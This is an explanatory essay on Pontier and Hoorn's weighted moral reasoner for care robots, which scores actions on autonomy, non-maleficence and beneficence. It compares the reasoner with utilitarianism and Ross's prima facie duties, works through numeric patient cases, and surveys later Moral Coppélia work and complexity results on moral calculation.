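# Approximating total utility with three weighted moral goals: autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence in a computational moral reasoner

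## Utility, moral duties and the principles of medical ethics

A patient has an infection that will probably kill him if it is left untreated. He refuses to take an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure it. His care robot can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind.

In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) described a program that chooses between actions without working out their consequences for everyone. The program scores each action by how well it serves three weighted moral goals: autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. Pontier and Hoorn suggested that the score could be seen as an estimate of the action's effect on total utility.

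That suggestion combines judging acts by their results with judging them by duties, two traditions that philosophers usually treat as opposed. The three goals come from medical ethics, and so does the case, which the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock discussed in their 1989 book *Deciding for Others* with a human health care worker in place of the robot.

### Total utility and expected utility

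Utility here is a measure of happiness or well-being. Total utility is the sum of well-being over everyone an act affects, including the patient, his family, the staff and anyone affected less directly. Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the available one likely to bring the greatest net good, with everyone's good counting equally. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, cite it as a well-known theory on which ethics can be computed, and they recall that Jeremy Bentham called the procedure "moral arithmetic" in the eighteenth century. Somebody must first decide what counts as good. On the most popular version, only pleasure and displeasure count, and Bentham saw that one would probably need a scale for their intensity and duration in each person.

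Nobody at the bedside knows which outcome will follow, so the calculation has to run on probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

Expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × total utility of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × total utility of outcome 2) + …

In an example with invented figures, the patient's survival is worth 80 units of well-being to him and 20 to his family, 100 in total, and his death counts as 0. If the robot accepts the refusal, he has one chance in ten of recovering unaided, and the expected utility is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. If the robot tries again, his chance of survival rises to 0.6, but the distress from renewed pressure lowers his well-being by 5 units whether or not he survives. The expected utility is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × (−5) = 55, so an act utilitarian would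 have the robot try again.

Suppose that he refuses because his religion forbids medicine, and that life after breaking the prohibition would be worth −10 to him instead of 80. Survival by way of the drug then totals 10 for him and his family together, less the 5 for distress. Trying again has a utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, assuming that the drug accounts for every survival in that branch, while accepting his refusal still has a utility of 10. Accepting is now better, but only because of how the treatment would affect his well-being, since the sum gives no separate value to his right to decide.

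Pontier and Hoorn's paper also contains a quantity called "ExpectedUtility", which multiplies an agent's belief that an action helps a goal by the goal's importance to that agent. Despite its name, this quantity differs from the probability-weighted sum.

### Ross's prima facie duties

In *The Right and the Good*, the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) denied that the total good an act produces determines whether it is right. His main target was G. E. Moore's version of utilitarianism, which Ross named ideal utilitarianism and which counts things besides pleasure, such as knowledge, as good in themselves. He reasoned that refuting this version would also refute the version that counts only pleasure, because both assume that the right act is the one that produces the most good.

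Ross's test case is a promise. Keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and all the other consequences are equal. Ideal utilitarianism then requires breaking it, but Ross thought that on reflection we would want a much greater disparity before we agreed. A utilitarian can answer that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises by some amount x and breaking one weakens it by some amount y. Ross replied by supposing that breaking the promise produces slightly more than 1,000 + x + y units for the other person. After subtracting y for the damaged trust, breaking it still produces slightly more good than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to break it, and Ross's doubt that so small a gain is enough still applies.

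Ross replaced the single principle with a list of prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a more pressing duty overrides it in the case at hand. He named fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for one's own wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He then folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which leaves five (*William David Ross*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). He apologised for the Latin phrase because it suggests a duty that appears at first sight and may turn out to be an illusion, whereas an overridden duty still exists. Ross held that someone who breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress may be doing right, but will feel some compunction and ought to make it up to the person let down.

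For Ross, a person's actual duty is whichever available act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This resembles a sum, and a programmer might want to assign numbers to the duties, but Ross did not think a general rule could supply them. He held that the duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of weight, and that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to do good. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for weighing one duty against another. He compared the task to judging a poem, because nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from its particular beauties and defects. Borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, he said that the decision rests with perception, and he called this sense of one's duty "highly fallible".

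John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no account of their weights is "but half a conception". Ross had already partly answered this objection by arguing that a utilitarian who admits more than one kind of good must also rely on opinion when knowledge competes with pleasure. That reply works against Moore but is weaker against someone who thinks well-being is the only good. Even so, Ross thought it illusory to suppose that anyone could readily apply a test that depends on all the pleasure an act will ever cause.

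In 1932, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge raised a different objection that bears more directly on whether duties track the good. Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but Peter then contracts an illness and can never use the violin again. The promise seems to lapse. Ross replied that when the promise was made, both men took for granted that it depended on Peter being able to use the violin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a utilitarian explanation for why they would assume this: no good would come of insisting on the string. If many promises are like this one, the duty to keep them follows the good more closely than the 1,000-unit example suggests, though perhaps not completely.

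### Four principles for medicine

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Beauchamp and Childress set out four principles of this kind for medicine. The book grew out of lectures they gave at Georgetown University in the mid-1970s to scientists, physicians, nurses, policy experts and journalists. Beauchamp, if pressed, favoured a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while Childress, influenced by Ross, favoured one built on rules of duty, but they found that they could agree on the principles without settling the dispute. This is useful in practice because, as Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, hospital ethics consultants cannot debate the fundamental theories every day before they give advice.

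Pontier and Hoorn took their list of principles from Gillon's *Medical ethics* (1994), which summarized the approach for readers of the *British Medical Journal*. Gillon adopted the principles from Beauchamp and Childress and paired them with a question about scope, meaning whom one owes each duty to.

Respect for autonomy is the duty to respect a person's informed and uncoerced decisions. Gillon describes autonomy as "deliberated self rule" and uses it to explain the need for consent, confidentiality and honesty with patients. Beneficence is the duty to promote a person's welfare, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Gillon defines justice as fair adjudication between competing claims about scarce resources, rights or the law. Pontier and Hoorn left justice out because the expert cases they wanted to match involve conflicts among the other three principles.

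Gillon thinks a doctor should consider beneficence and non-maleficence together and aim at net benefit. He still treats them as separate duties because one person sometimes owes another no help. A doctor on a train may have no duty to improve the health of the stranger opposite, but she still has a duty not to injure him. Some philosophers doubt that non-maleficence should be a separate duty. David Phillips, a sympathetic reader of Ross, argued in 2019 for dropping it from Ross's list, partly because it is hard to explain why, if harm is what matters, it would be wrong to harm one person when doing so would save two others from the same harm.

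In the antibiotic case, non-maleficence and beneficence are hard to separate. The infection does the harm, and a robot that accepts the refusal only fails to prevent it. Pontier and Hoorn's test cases nevertheless classify harm that a carer allows to happen as a matter of non-maleficence, so the patient's death counts against accepting the refusal under both duties.

Gillon asks doctors to do something close to an expected-value calculation when they weigh benefit against harm. On his account, a low probability of death matters less than a high one, so doctors need good research on these probabilities. But the value of an outcome depends on the patient, so doctors also need to hear from the patient to estimate it. A mastectomy may be a net benefit for one woman with breast cancer, while another may find losing a breast so harmful that a longer life cannot outweigh it.

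None of the four principles has priority in the abstract. Beauchamp and Childress reject the common charge that their scheme ranks autonomy highest, citing forcible quarantine and warnings that breach a patient's confidentiality as cases where other considerations can prevail. When principles conflict, they use specification (adding content to a general principle until it fits the situation) and balancing (judging the relative weight of the principles in that situation). Gillon writes that the approach has no method for choosing between the principles, and that this disappoints people who expect to feed the relevant facts into a computer and get the answer.

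### When a decision is fully autonomous

How the robot should respond to the patient's refusal of the antibiotic depends heavily on how autonomous the refusal is. Pontier and Hoorn take their conditions for an autonomous decision from a 2001 textbook by Thomas Mappes and David DeGrazia. The decision must be intentional and based on a sufficient understanding of the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values likely to change over time.

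These conditions distinguish two versions of Buchanan and Brock's case. In the first, the patient has an irrational fear of medicines. Perhaps a relative died shortly after taking one, and he now believes that any medicine will kill him. This fear is an internal constraint, so his decision is not fully autonomous, and the ethicists would have the health care worker try again to change his mind. In the second, he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. Buchanan and Brock regard that decision as fully autonomous and would have the worker accept it, even though he will probably die without treatment, as in the first version. This is a competent refusal, in which a fully autonomous patient turns down treatment that would greatly benefit him.

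The conditions are harder to apply than this pair of cases suggests. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether pressure from a religious leader might count as an external constraint on the second patient. They also notice that including pain on the list has an awkward consequence, since the hopeless suffering that leads a patient to ask to die would also keep that patient from counting as fully autonomous.

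Gillon treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as relative to the decision at hand. A young child may be autonomous enough to choose her food and clothes but not enough for doctors to respect her refusal of an operation. He says an adequately autonomous person may need, among other things, accurate knowledge, the ability to think about herself over time, "what if" reasoning and some willpower, all of which vary by degree. A program that gives special treatment to *full* autonomy therefore needs a sharp threshold, which someone has to set before the program can score anything.

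### Duties and the greatest good

Pontier and Hoorn propose that duties can serve as "a useful model to maximize the total amount of utility". Ross, whose notion of a prima facie duty lies behind their list, took nearly the opposite view. He allowed that right acts may happen to produce the most good, but held that whether they do "has no importance for moral theory". He also doubted that anyone could find out, since this would require tracing the consequences of a large variety of acts that people judge right, for everyone affected, into an unending future. He remarked that utilitarians had not attempted even the limited version of this inquiry that was possible.

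Combining moral duties to approximate total utility also raises a structural difficulty. Ross understood beneficence as the duty to produce as much good as possible, so that one duty covers the utilitarian's whole objective, and Ross's other duties cover what it leaves out. Adding those duties to beneficence gives a measure of rightness, not a better estimate of the good. In medicine the difficulty is different, because beneficence there mostly concerns one patient's welfare, while total utility also includes the welfare of relatives, staff and other patients. Justice is the principle that deals most directly with competing claims between people, but Pontier and Hoorn set it aside.

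Beauchamp and Childress's work gives the proposal more support. Beauchamp's own leanings show that someone who cares chiefly about consequences can accept the four principles, and he and Childress argued in the early editions of their book that different ethical theories converge on them. But they did not argue that scores on the principles would match total utility, which is a much stronger claim. Gillon, writing about how to share out scarce resources, warned against turning moral choices into apparently scientific formulas, and gave as an example the costed quality-adjusted life year, a unit that health economists use to compare treatments.

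*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, argues that specifying the four principles or weighing them against each other requires a theory of what is good and bad for human beings, which Beauchamp and Childress's approach lacks. Total utility could fill this gap, but using it this way is Pontier and Hoorn's own step. It brings them close to two-level utilitarianism, the view that people should mostly follow simple moral rules because doing so produces more utility than calculating case by case.

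## How the weighted moral reasoner works

Pontier and Hoorn's program takes a list of actions available to the robot, three moral goals with a fixed weight each, and a number for each pairing of an action with a goal. It multiplies each number by the goal's weight, adds the results for each action, applies one extra rule and picks the action with the highest total. The calculation is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Pontier and Hoorn presented the program at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Sapporo in August 2012.

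### From actions to a score

Someone first has to list the possible actions. In the antibiotic case there are two: accepting the refusal and trying again. The program compares only the listed actions, so it won't evaluate a compromise, such as coming back the next day with a doctor, unless someone has included it.

Each action has three facilitation beliefs, one per goal. A belief of −1 means the action fully hinders the goal, 0 means it makes no difference, and 1 means it fully serves the goal. Each goal also has an ambition level, which is its weight and stays the same from case to case.

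| Moral goal | Ambition level |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.74 |
| Beneficence | 0.52 |

The morality score of an action is the sum of the three products:

Morality score = (autonomy belief × 1) + (non-maleficence belief × 0.74) + (beneficence belief × 0.52)

Before the program applies the extra rule, scores run from −2.26 to 2.26. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so the program picks the least bad action even if every available action scores badly. Pontier and Hoorn describe no threshold below which it would decline to choose or call in a person.

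The paper presents the program as a network, with lines from the moral goals to the actions and a facilitation belief on each line. It therefore calls the program partly connectionist. Connectionist systems are built from simple connected units, and in many of them training adjusts the strength of the connections, but here people set both the beliefs and the weights.

### An invented case

An elderly woman has come home after a fall. She refuses to use her walking frame on a day when a new painkiller has made her drowsy, and since the effects of medication count as an internal constraint, her refusal is not fully autonomous. Her care robot can accept the refusal, try to persuade her, or block her way to the stairs. A nurse enters these beliefs:

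| Action | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Morality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| Try to persuade her | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Block the stairs | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.20 |

The sum for persuasion is −0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.52, or −0.300 + 0.296 + 0.156 = 0.152. This is the highest score, so the robot tries to persuade her. Blocking the stairs would do more to prevent a fall, but it gains about 0.70 on the two welfare goals and loses 0.90 on autonomy.

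Persuading scores only about 0.10 higher than accepting, and a small change of judgment reverses the order. If the nurse thinks the stairs are half as dangerous and enters −0.2 and 0.2 for non-maleficence in the first two rows, accepting rises to 0.20 and persuading falls to almost zero. The robot then accepts instead of persuading, with the same weights.

### A bonus for full autonomy

The next day the drowsiness has worn off. The woman understands the risk of falling and still refuses the frame. The nurse now regards the refusal as fully autonomous and raises the autonomy belief for accepting it from 0.5 to 1. With the nurse's original figures for the other goals, accepting the refusal scores 0.55 and is chosen on the weighted score alone.

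The autonomy rule then adds 2 points, for a total of 2.55. Pontier and Hoorn included the rule so that the program would never question the decision of a fully autonomous patient. It doesn't change the choice in this case because the possible harm is moderate. In their six tests, it changed the choice only for the patient whose religion forbade the antibiotic.

Adding two points is enough in most situations for an action that fully respects autonomy to outscore its competitors. If such an action does as badly as possible on the other two goals, its weighted sum is 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, which the rule raises to 1.74. A competing action that leaves autonomy untouched and does perfectly on the other goals reaches only 1.26, and one that hinders autonomy scores lower still.

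However, the guarantee has a gap, because a competing action with an autonomy belief above 0.48 and the maximum belief for the other two goals would score more than 1.74 without any bonus. For example, if someone rated a gentle reminder at 0.6 for autonomy and gave it the maximum for the other goals, it would score 1.86 and beat plain acceptance. This may be harmless, since a reminder hardly overrides anyone, and in Pontier and Hoorn's tests the autonomy belief for trying again was always −0.5.

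The program counts autonomy as full only when the autonomy belief is exactly 1. Raising the belief from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 to the score, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds 2.01. Because the program has no separate entry for the patient's competence, whoever decides to enter 1 has a near-veto.

### The formula in Silicon Coppélia

The multiplication of belief by ambition comes from Silicon Coppélia, an earlier model by Hoorn, Pontier and Ghazanfar Siddiqui of how an artificial agent might respond emotionally to a person and decide what to do. The model is named after Coppélia, a dancing doll who made a human fall in love with her (Hoorn, Baier and colleagues, *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, 2021). The agent has simulated feelings of involvement (warmth and a tendency to approach) and distance (coldness and a tendency to avoid), and it can have both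 towards the same person at once.

Beside these feelings, the agent calculates how useful each action would be to itself:

Expected utility for the agent = facilitation belief × ambition level

Ambition levels in Silicon Coppélia run from −1 to 1, and a negative level marks something the agent wants to avoid. A companion robot might have an ambition of −0.5 for boring its user. If it believes that telling a joke hinders boredom, with a belief value of −0.8, multiplying belief by ambition gives −0.8 × −0.5 = 0.4, and the joke counts as useful.

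To build the moral reasoner, Pontier and Hoorn replaced the agent's own goals with the three moral goals, gave them all positive ambition levels and added up the products. They point out that the calculation is similar to the original one. The main change is that an ambition level now represents how much a duty should count instead of how much the agent wants something, and the total is meant to estimate expected utility for everyone instead of just the agent.

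Pontier and Hoorn support the new interpretation by citing the psychologist Donald Super, who wrote in 1973 that "values are objectives that one seeks to attain to satisfy a need". If autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence are values in this sense, an agent that serves them will satisfy everyone's needs as far as possible.

This connection is weak because Super's remark links the values someone pursues to a need but offers no way to add up needs across people. The formula doesn't represent individuals either. The patient's daughter, or the next person waiting for the nurse, affects the score only if whoever chose the three beliefs considered her. The published test cases describe effects on the patient alone, so they don't test the part of the claim about "everyone".

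### What one number has to hold

An expected-utility calculation has separate entries for an outcome's probability and its value, and can also have one for each person's well-being. A facilitation belief combines all of these into a single number. For example, a belief of 0.5 for beneficence might represent a moderate improvement that is certain, an even chance of a great improvement, or a great improvement for one of two people, and the program treats all three the same way.

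That doesn't necessarily cause an error. If someone multiplies the chance of benefit by its size before entering the number, the number still includes everything needed to calculate expected utility. But the person has then done part of the utilitarian calculation themselves, so the program does only the rest.

The limits of the scale are a harder problem to solve. In the antibiotic case, trying again to save one life already has a belief of 1 for both non-maleficence and beneficence, so an action that could save five lives cannot score higher. Someone could rescale the beliefs so that one life counts as 0.2 and five as 1, but trying again in the antibiotic case would then score much lower than it did in Pontier and Hoorn's test, and autonomy would outweigh it far more easily.

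Pontier and Hoorn's moral score has no separate variable for probability, unlike two related models. EMA, a model of emotion, rates whether an event supports or hinders an agent and separately estimates how probable a state of the world is. Silicon Coppélia, which Hoorn and colleagues describe as partly descended from EMA, uses the likelihood of reaching a goal when it generates emotions such as hope.

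People also supplied the numbers in the tests. Pontier and Hoorn say that they took the beliefs from Buchanan and Brock's analysis, but they give no procedure for turning an ethical discussion into numbers. Every belief they used is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Before the program started, someone had decided whether the patient's fear was irrational, how severe the harm would be and how much a second attempt at persuasion would intrude on his choice. A robot at the bedside would have to find these things out itself or ask someone, and the program contains no method for either.

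### Why these goals, in this order

Pontier and Hoorn chose the three goals to fit Buchanan and Brock's dilemmas. Leaving out justice has little effect in these cases because nobody else is competing for the antibiotic. It would matter if the robot had two patients but only enough time to help one of them.

Pontier and Hoorn, like Gillon, placed truthfulness and confidentiality under autonomy. If a robot lied to a patient to make him swallow a pill, its autonomy belief for that action would be lower, but there would be no separate penalty for lying. A lie that left the patient's choice mostly unchanged would therefore barely affect the score. Ross would have counted the lie itself as a breach of fidelity.

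Pontier and Hoorn chose medicine because they thought it had more agreement about right conduct than other fields. They borrowed Anderson and Anderson's 2007 argument that medicine has an ethically defensible goal, health, while in business or law the goal may be money or helping a "bad guy". The choice was also practical, because the World Health Organization expected a shortage of care staff and robots were already in use with patients. Researchers had used mobile robots in the treatment of autistic children and Paro, a robotic baby seal, with people who had Alzheimer's disease.

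Pontier and Hoorn also report evidence that this agreement has limits. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe found that the meaning and ranking of values in care varied with the type of care, the task, the carer and the patient. In one hospital, workers on the postnatal ward loved a robot called TUG, while those on the oncology ward found it so rude and annoying that some kicked it. If the ranking changes between wards, one fixed set of weights will be wrong for some of them.

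The order of the weights comes from a consensus in medical ethics that Anderson and Anderson reported in 2008. On their account, a health care worker should challenge a patient's decision only if the patient is not capable of a fully autonomous decision and accepting the patient's choice would also violate non-maleficence or *severely* violate beneficence. Pontier and Hoorn concluded that autonomy comes first, because the other duties matter only when the patient is not fully autonomous. They placed non-maleficence before beneficence because any violation of non-maleficence can justify a challenge, while a violation of beneficence must be severe.

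The consensus is conditional, however, and a weighted sum with the chosen weights cannot express the condition. Non-maleficence and beneficence have a combined weight of 1.26, so they can outweigh autonomy even when a patient is fully autonomous. The autonomy rule is there to enforce the condition.

Pontier and Hoorn give no derivation of the exact weights. The reported consensus supports only their order, which weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 would preserve just as well as 1, 0.74 and 0.52. The published weights imply, for example, that a complete failure of beneficence is about 70 per cent as bad as a complete failure of non-maleficence. Neither the consensus nor any measurement in the paper supports that ratio. An estimate of total utility would need such support, because the weights determine how much of one good the program gives up for another.

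### Autonomy in two parts

*Moral Coppélia* (2014), by Pontier, the medical ethicist Guy Widdershoven and colleagues, describes an enlarged version of the moral reasoner, which the group had by then named Moral Coppélia. This version adds justice as a fourth goal, ranked below beneficence, but the paper does not state its weight. The paper calls this order of goals standard, though not "carved in stone", and cites Beauchamp and Childress's textbook in support. However, Beauchamp and Childress deny that their scheme ranks autonomy highest.

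A larger change concerns autonomy. Critics had complained that Beauchamp and Childress focus too much on the moment of decision. In response, Pontier and colleagues distinguished negative from positive autonomy, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture on two concepts of liberty. Negative autonomy is self-determination, or freedom from interference by others. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice that fits one's own values and plans.

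The program calculates each part from three quantities between 0 and 1:

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Negative autonomy = (weight × privacy) + (weight × mental integrity) + (weight × physical integrity)

Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

The reasoner multiplies the components of positive autonomy because a person needs all of them to make a considered choice. Someone who knows nothing about the consequences of a decision cannot make such a choice, however clearly they think, so a zero for any component makes positive autonomy zero. Negative autonomy is a weighted sum because a person who has lost some privacy can still control their own body and mind. The last step multiplies positive and negative autonomy, since a person needs both the ability to deliberate and freedom from interference by others.

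Before choosing, the program estimates how each available action would change the six quantities. For example, a man with a severe addiction might refuse to go into rehabilitation. Pontier and colleagues think that in cases like this, a temporary loss of freedom can lead to better thinking and reflection later. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the weights of 0.2 for privacy and 0.4 for each kind of integrity.

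| Quantity | Leave him at home | Admit him for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cognitive functioning | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reflection | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Positive autonomy** | **0.16** | **0.58** |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mental integrity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Physical integrity | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Negative autonomy** | **1** | **0.66** |
| **Autonomy** | **0.16** | **0.38** |

Admitting him against his will more than doubles his autonomy on this measure, so the goal of autonomy itself now favours coercion.

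But the result depends on when one measures his autonomy. The second column combines his loss of freedom during the stay with the clearer thinking he should have by the end of it. On his first day in the clinic, his thinking is no better than it was at home, and his autonomy is 0.16 × 0.66 = 0.11, lower than if he had stayed at home. After his release, he has both clearer thinking and his freedom, and his autonomy is 0.58. The formulas contain no variable for time, so someone has to choose when to measure autonomy.

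The new calculation also changes what it means to serve autonomy. In the 2012 program, an action did well if it respected the patient's decision, whereas in the twofold version it does well if it leaves the patient with more autonomy. A utilitarian may welcome this change, because an amount of autonomy fits more easily into a calculation of good results than respect for a decision does. But the change is a loss for a patient who wants the robot to accept a refusal.

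Pontier and colleagues acknowledge that people often use positive autonomy to justify overruling unhealthy wishes, and that it can come to resemble beneficence. They reply that reflection does not always lead to the healthy choice, giving the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who deliberately refuse blood transfusions.

The paper's own example, a patient who refuses a transfusion, is difficult for the formula. If she has 0.9 for each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection, and 1 for freedom from interference, her autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.73. Accepting her refusal then scores 0.73 if it contributes nothing to the other goals. Leaving justice aside, a forced transfusion that reduced her autonomy to zero but fully served non-maleficence and beneficence would score 1.26 on the 2012 weights, so the program would choose it. Even if all four of her values were 1, accepting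 her refusal would score only 1.

The autonomy rule could prevent this, but the 2014 paper omits it from the score formula. If the rule were restored, it would help less than before, because it requires a value of exactly 1 and a product reaches 1 only when every factor does. A patient with 0.99 for reflection and 1 for everything else would not get the bonus.

### Judges, trolleys and later work

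In *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* (2013), Pontier and Widdershoven tested the twofold version on Dutch law cases about medical decisions and found that it matched the judge's decision in a number of them. According to Pontier and colleagues, long-term positive autonomy sometimes outweighed short-term negative autonomy in these cases, so coercion seemed justified. The match suggests that the formula can represent the familiar legal argument that constraining people now may restore their ability to choose later. But a judge's ruling is another expert verdict, and agreeing with it does not show that the patients were better off.

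The group also connected the moral reasoner to the simulated feelings in Silicon Coppélia. Pontier and Hoorn had suggested in 2012 that the weight given to morality should depend on the machine's purpose. In a system that advises doctors, the moral score should always be decisive, and ethicists might have to add further rules. Morality could have a little less weight in a companion robot and even less in a game character, since audiences often like naughty characters.

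Pontier and colleagues tested the combined system on two thought experiments. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone throws a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would throw the switch but would not push the stranger, although either act kills one person and saves five. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues had proposed, with support from brain scans, that the thought of pushing someone engages the emotions more strongly than the thought of throwing a switch. Pontier and colleagues attributed the difference to how close the stranger on the bridge is standing.

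Their combined system chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction:

Expected satisfaction = (weight × morality score) + (weight × expected utility for the agent) + (weight × expected emotional state)

The last term measures how close an action would bring the agent to its desired emotions. To calculate it, the system blends the agent's current emotion with beliefs such as "shoplifting will produce excitement at a level of 0.6".

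Suppose that saving the five scores 0.4 higher on morality than doing nothing in both cases, that morality and emotion have weights of 0.5 each, and that the agent has nothing of its own at stake. If throwing the switch lowers the emotional term by 0.1, acting still scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 higher overall than doing nothing. If pushing the stranger lowers it by 0.6, acting scores 0.10 lower, so the agent does nothing. Pontier and colleagues found that adding emotion in this way could account for people's different answers to the two cases, which moral principles alone could not.

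The emotional term makes the agent respond differently to two choices with the same death toll because people do, so this success has little to do with total utility. Pontier and colleagues give a nursing example in which one patient needs help with the toilet and five others need feeding. They suggest that the five would normally come first, but not if the one is your own little girl. An agent that copies this preference will describe people better, but a utilitarian who counts everyone equally would regard the preference as a bias. The same paper ties the weight of morality to a person's honesty and humility, and the group tested that version on 153 people's answers to questions about crime.

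Hoorn, Baier and others rebuilt Silicon Coppélia with fuzzy sets, which allow one feature of a robot or person to be both partly good and partly bad, and released the software for other researchers to alter. One of the main variables in this version, "Ethics", is the agent's assessment of someone else. For example, the agent judges a robot that never gossips as good and one that spies on its user as bad, and these judgments affect how involved or distant the agent feels. The 2012 reasoner had instead used the moral score to rank the agent's own possible actions.

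## Reasons for replacing the utility calculation

Pontier and Hoorn gave two reasons for using duties to approximate total utility. They wrote that in complex situations, working out every consequence of an action for everyone would take too much computation. They also thought that someone who aims at utility too directly may produce less of it. This second reason concerns human psychology, so it is harder to apply to a robot.

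### How fast the calculation grows

Suppose a care robot can choose from 5 actions at each step, and each action has 3 possible outcomes. There are 15 possible futures after one step, 225 after two, and 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, after ten. If each future affects 20 people, the robot has to estimate about 11.5 trillion amounts of well-being.

A computer that evaluated a billion futures per second would finish the ten-step calculation in just under ten minutes. Twenty steps would take it about ten million years. Better hardware doesn't help much, since a computer a thousand times faster could calculate only two more steps in the same time.

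Scoring 5 actions against 3 weighted goals takes 15 multiplications. A utility calculation that looks one step ahead, with 5 actions and 3 outcomes, also takes 15 once someone has supplied the utilities and probabilities. Most of the saving therefore comes from ignoring later steps, which a reasoner could do without using moral goals. If the weighted reasoner had to compare every sequence of ten actions, it would need about 29 million multiplications to score nearly 10 million sequences.

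The figure of 577 billion also assumes that no two futures lead to the same situation. If 1,000 descriptions of the patient's condition cover everything that matters, the robot can work backwards from the last step and compare the 5 actions once for each description at each step. That takes 10 × 1,000 × 15 = 150,000 calculations. This method, called dynamic programming, works only if the robot can tell which description currently fits the patient.

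In the antibiotic case, the robot has two actions with two outcomes each. Calculating expected utility therefore takes four multiplications, so the amount of arithmetic isn't what makes the case difficult.

### Proofs about moral calculation

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. If the number of steps doubles with every added item, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve.

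*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with an agent that has a "causal oracle", an imaginary device that gives the moral value of any action's outcome in a single step. Choosing the best of *n* actions then takes *n* queries. If the agent adds up several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, it needs one query per value for each action. The weighted score also adds up several values, so with an oracle, calculating utility directly takes no more queries than scoring duties.

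Calculating utility becomes difficult when actions can be combined. Two drugs may each help a patient but be dangerous together, so the agent has to evaluate every combination separately. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if their order matters. Thirty actions give more than a billion, even if order is ignored.

Without the oracle, the agent has to predict outcomes itself. One tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and attaches probabilities to them. Calculating a probability in an arbitrary network, even approximately, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. If the agent can observe only part of its situation and has to plan indefinitely far ahead, the planning problem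 is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results mostly concern exact solutions and worst cases, and Stenseke notes that small problems may cause no trouble. Some large ones are also manageable. For example, a computer can quickly calculate the probabilities in a network where each event depends only on the one before it.

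*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies the narrower task of checking whether a finished plan is morally permissible. The utility of a plan is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end, so suffering along the way counts only if whoever builds the model records it as a fact that still holds then. The paper assumes that the planner knows exactly what each action does, so all of the difficulty comes from the number of alternatives the planner has to consider.

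| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harm | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no other plan reaches a better final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's principle | no other plan would have avoided any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete |

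The first check is quick because the planner only looks up a value for each action. The second may require it to consider every way of leaving actions out, or 1,024 possibilities for a plan of ten actions. Because this check is co-NP-complete, it probably has no fast general method, although anyone who finds a harmful action that the agent could have skipped can quickly prove that the plan fails. The PSPACE-complete check is at least as hard, and it requires the planner to consider plans that differ completely from the one it is checking.

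The last row is the most relevant to Pontier and Hoorn. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and Pontier and Hoorn's version of non-maleficence also covers harm that a carer allows. In Lindner and colleagues' model, the duty not to allow harm is as hard to check as utilitarianism, because a robot must know what else it could have done to tell whether it is allowing avoidable harm.

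Asimov's principle rules out every plan in the trolley and footbridge cases, because some other plan would have saved whoever dies. Pontier and Hoorn's duty instead has a weight, so other considerations can override it and the program can always choose a plan. But someone still has to work out which harms are avoidable before giving the duty a number.

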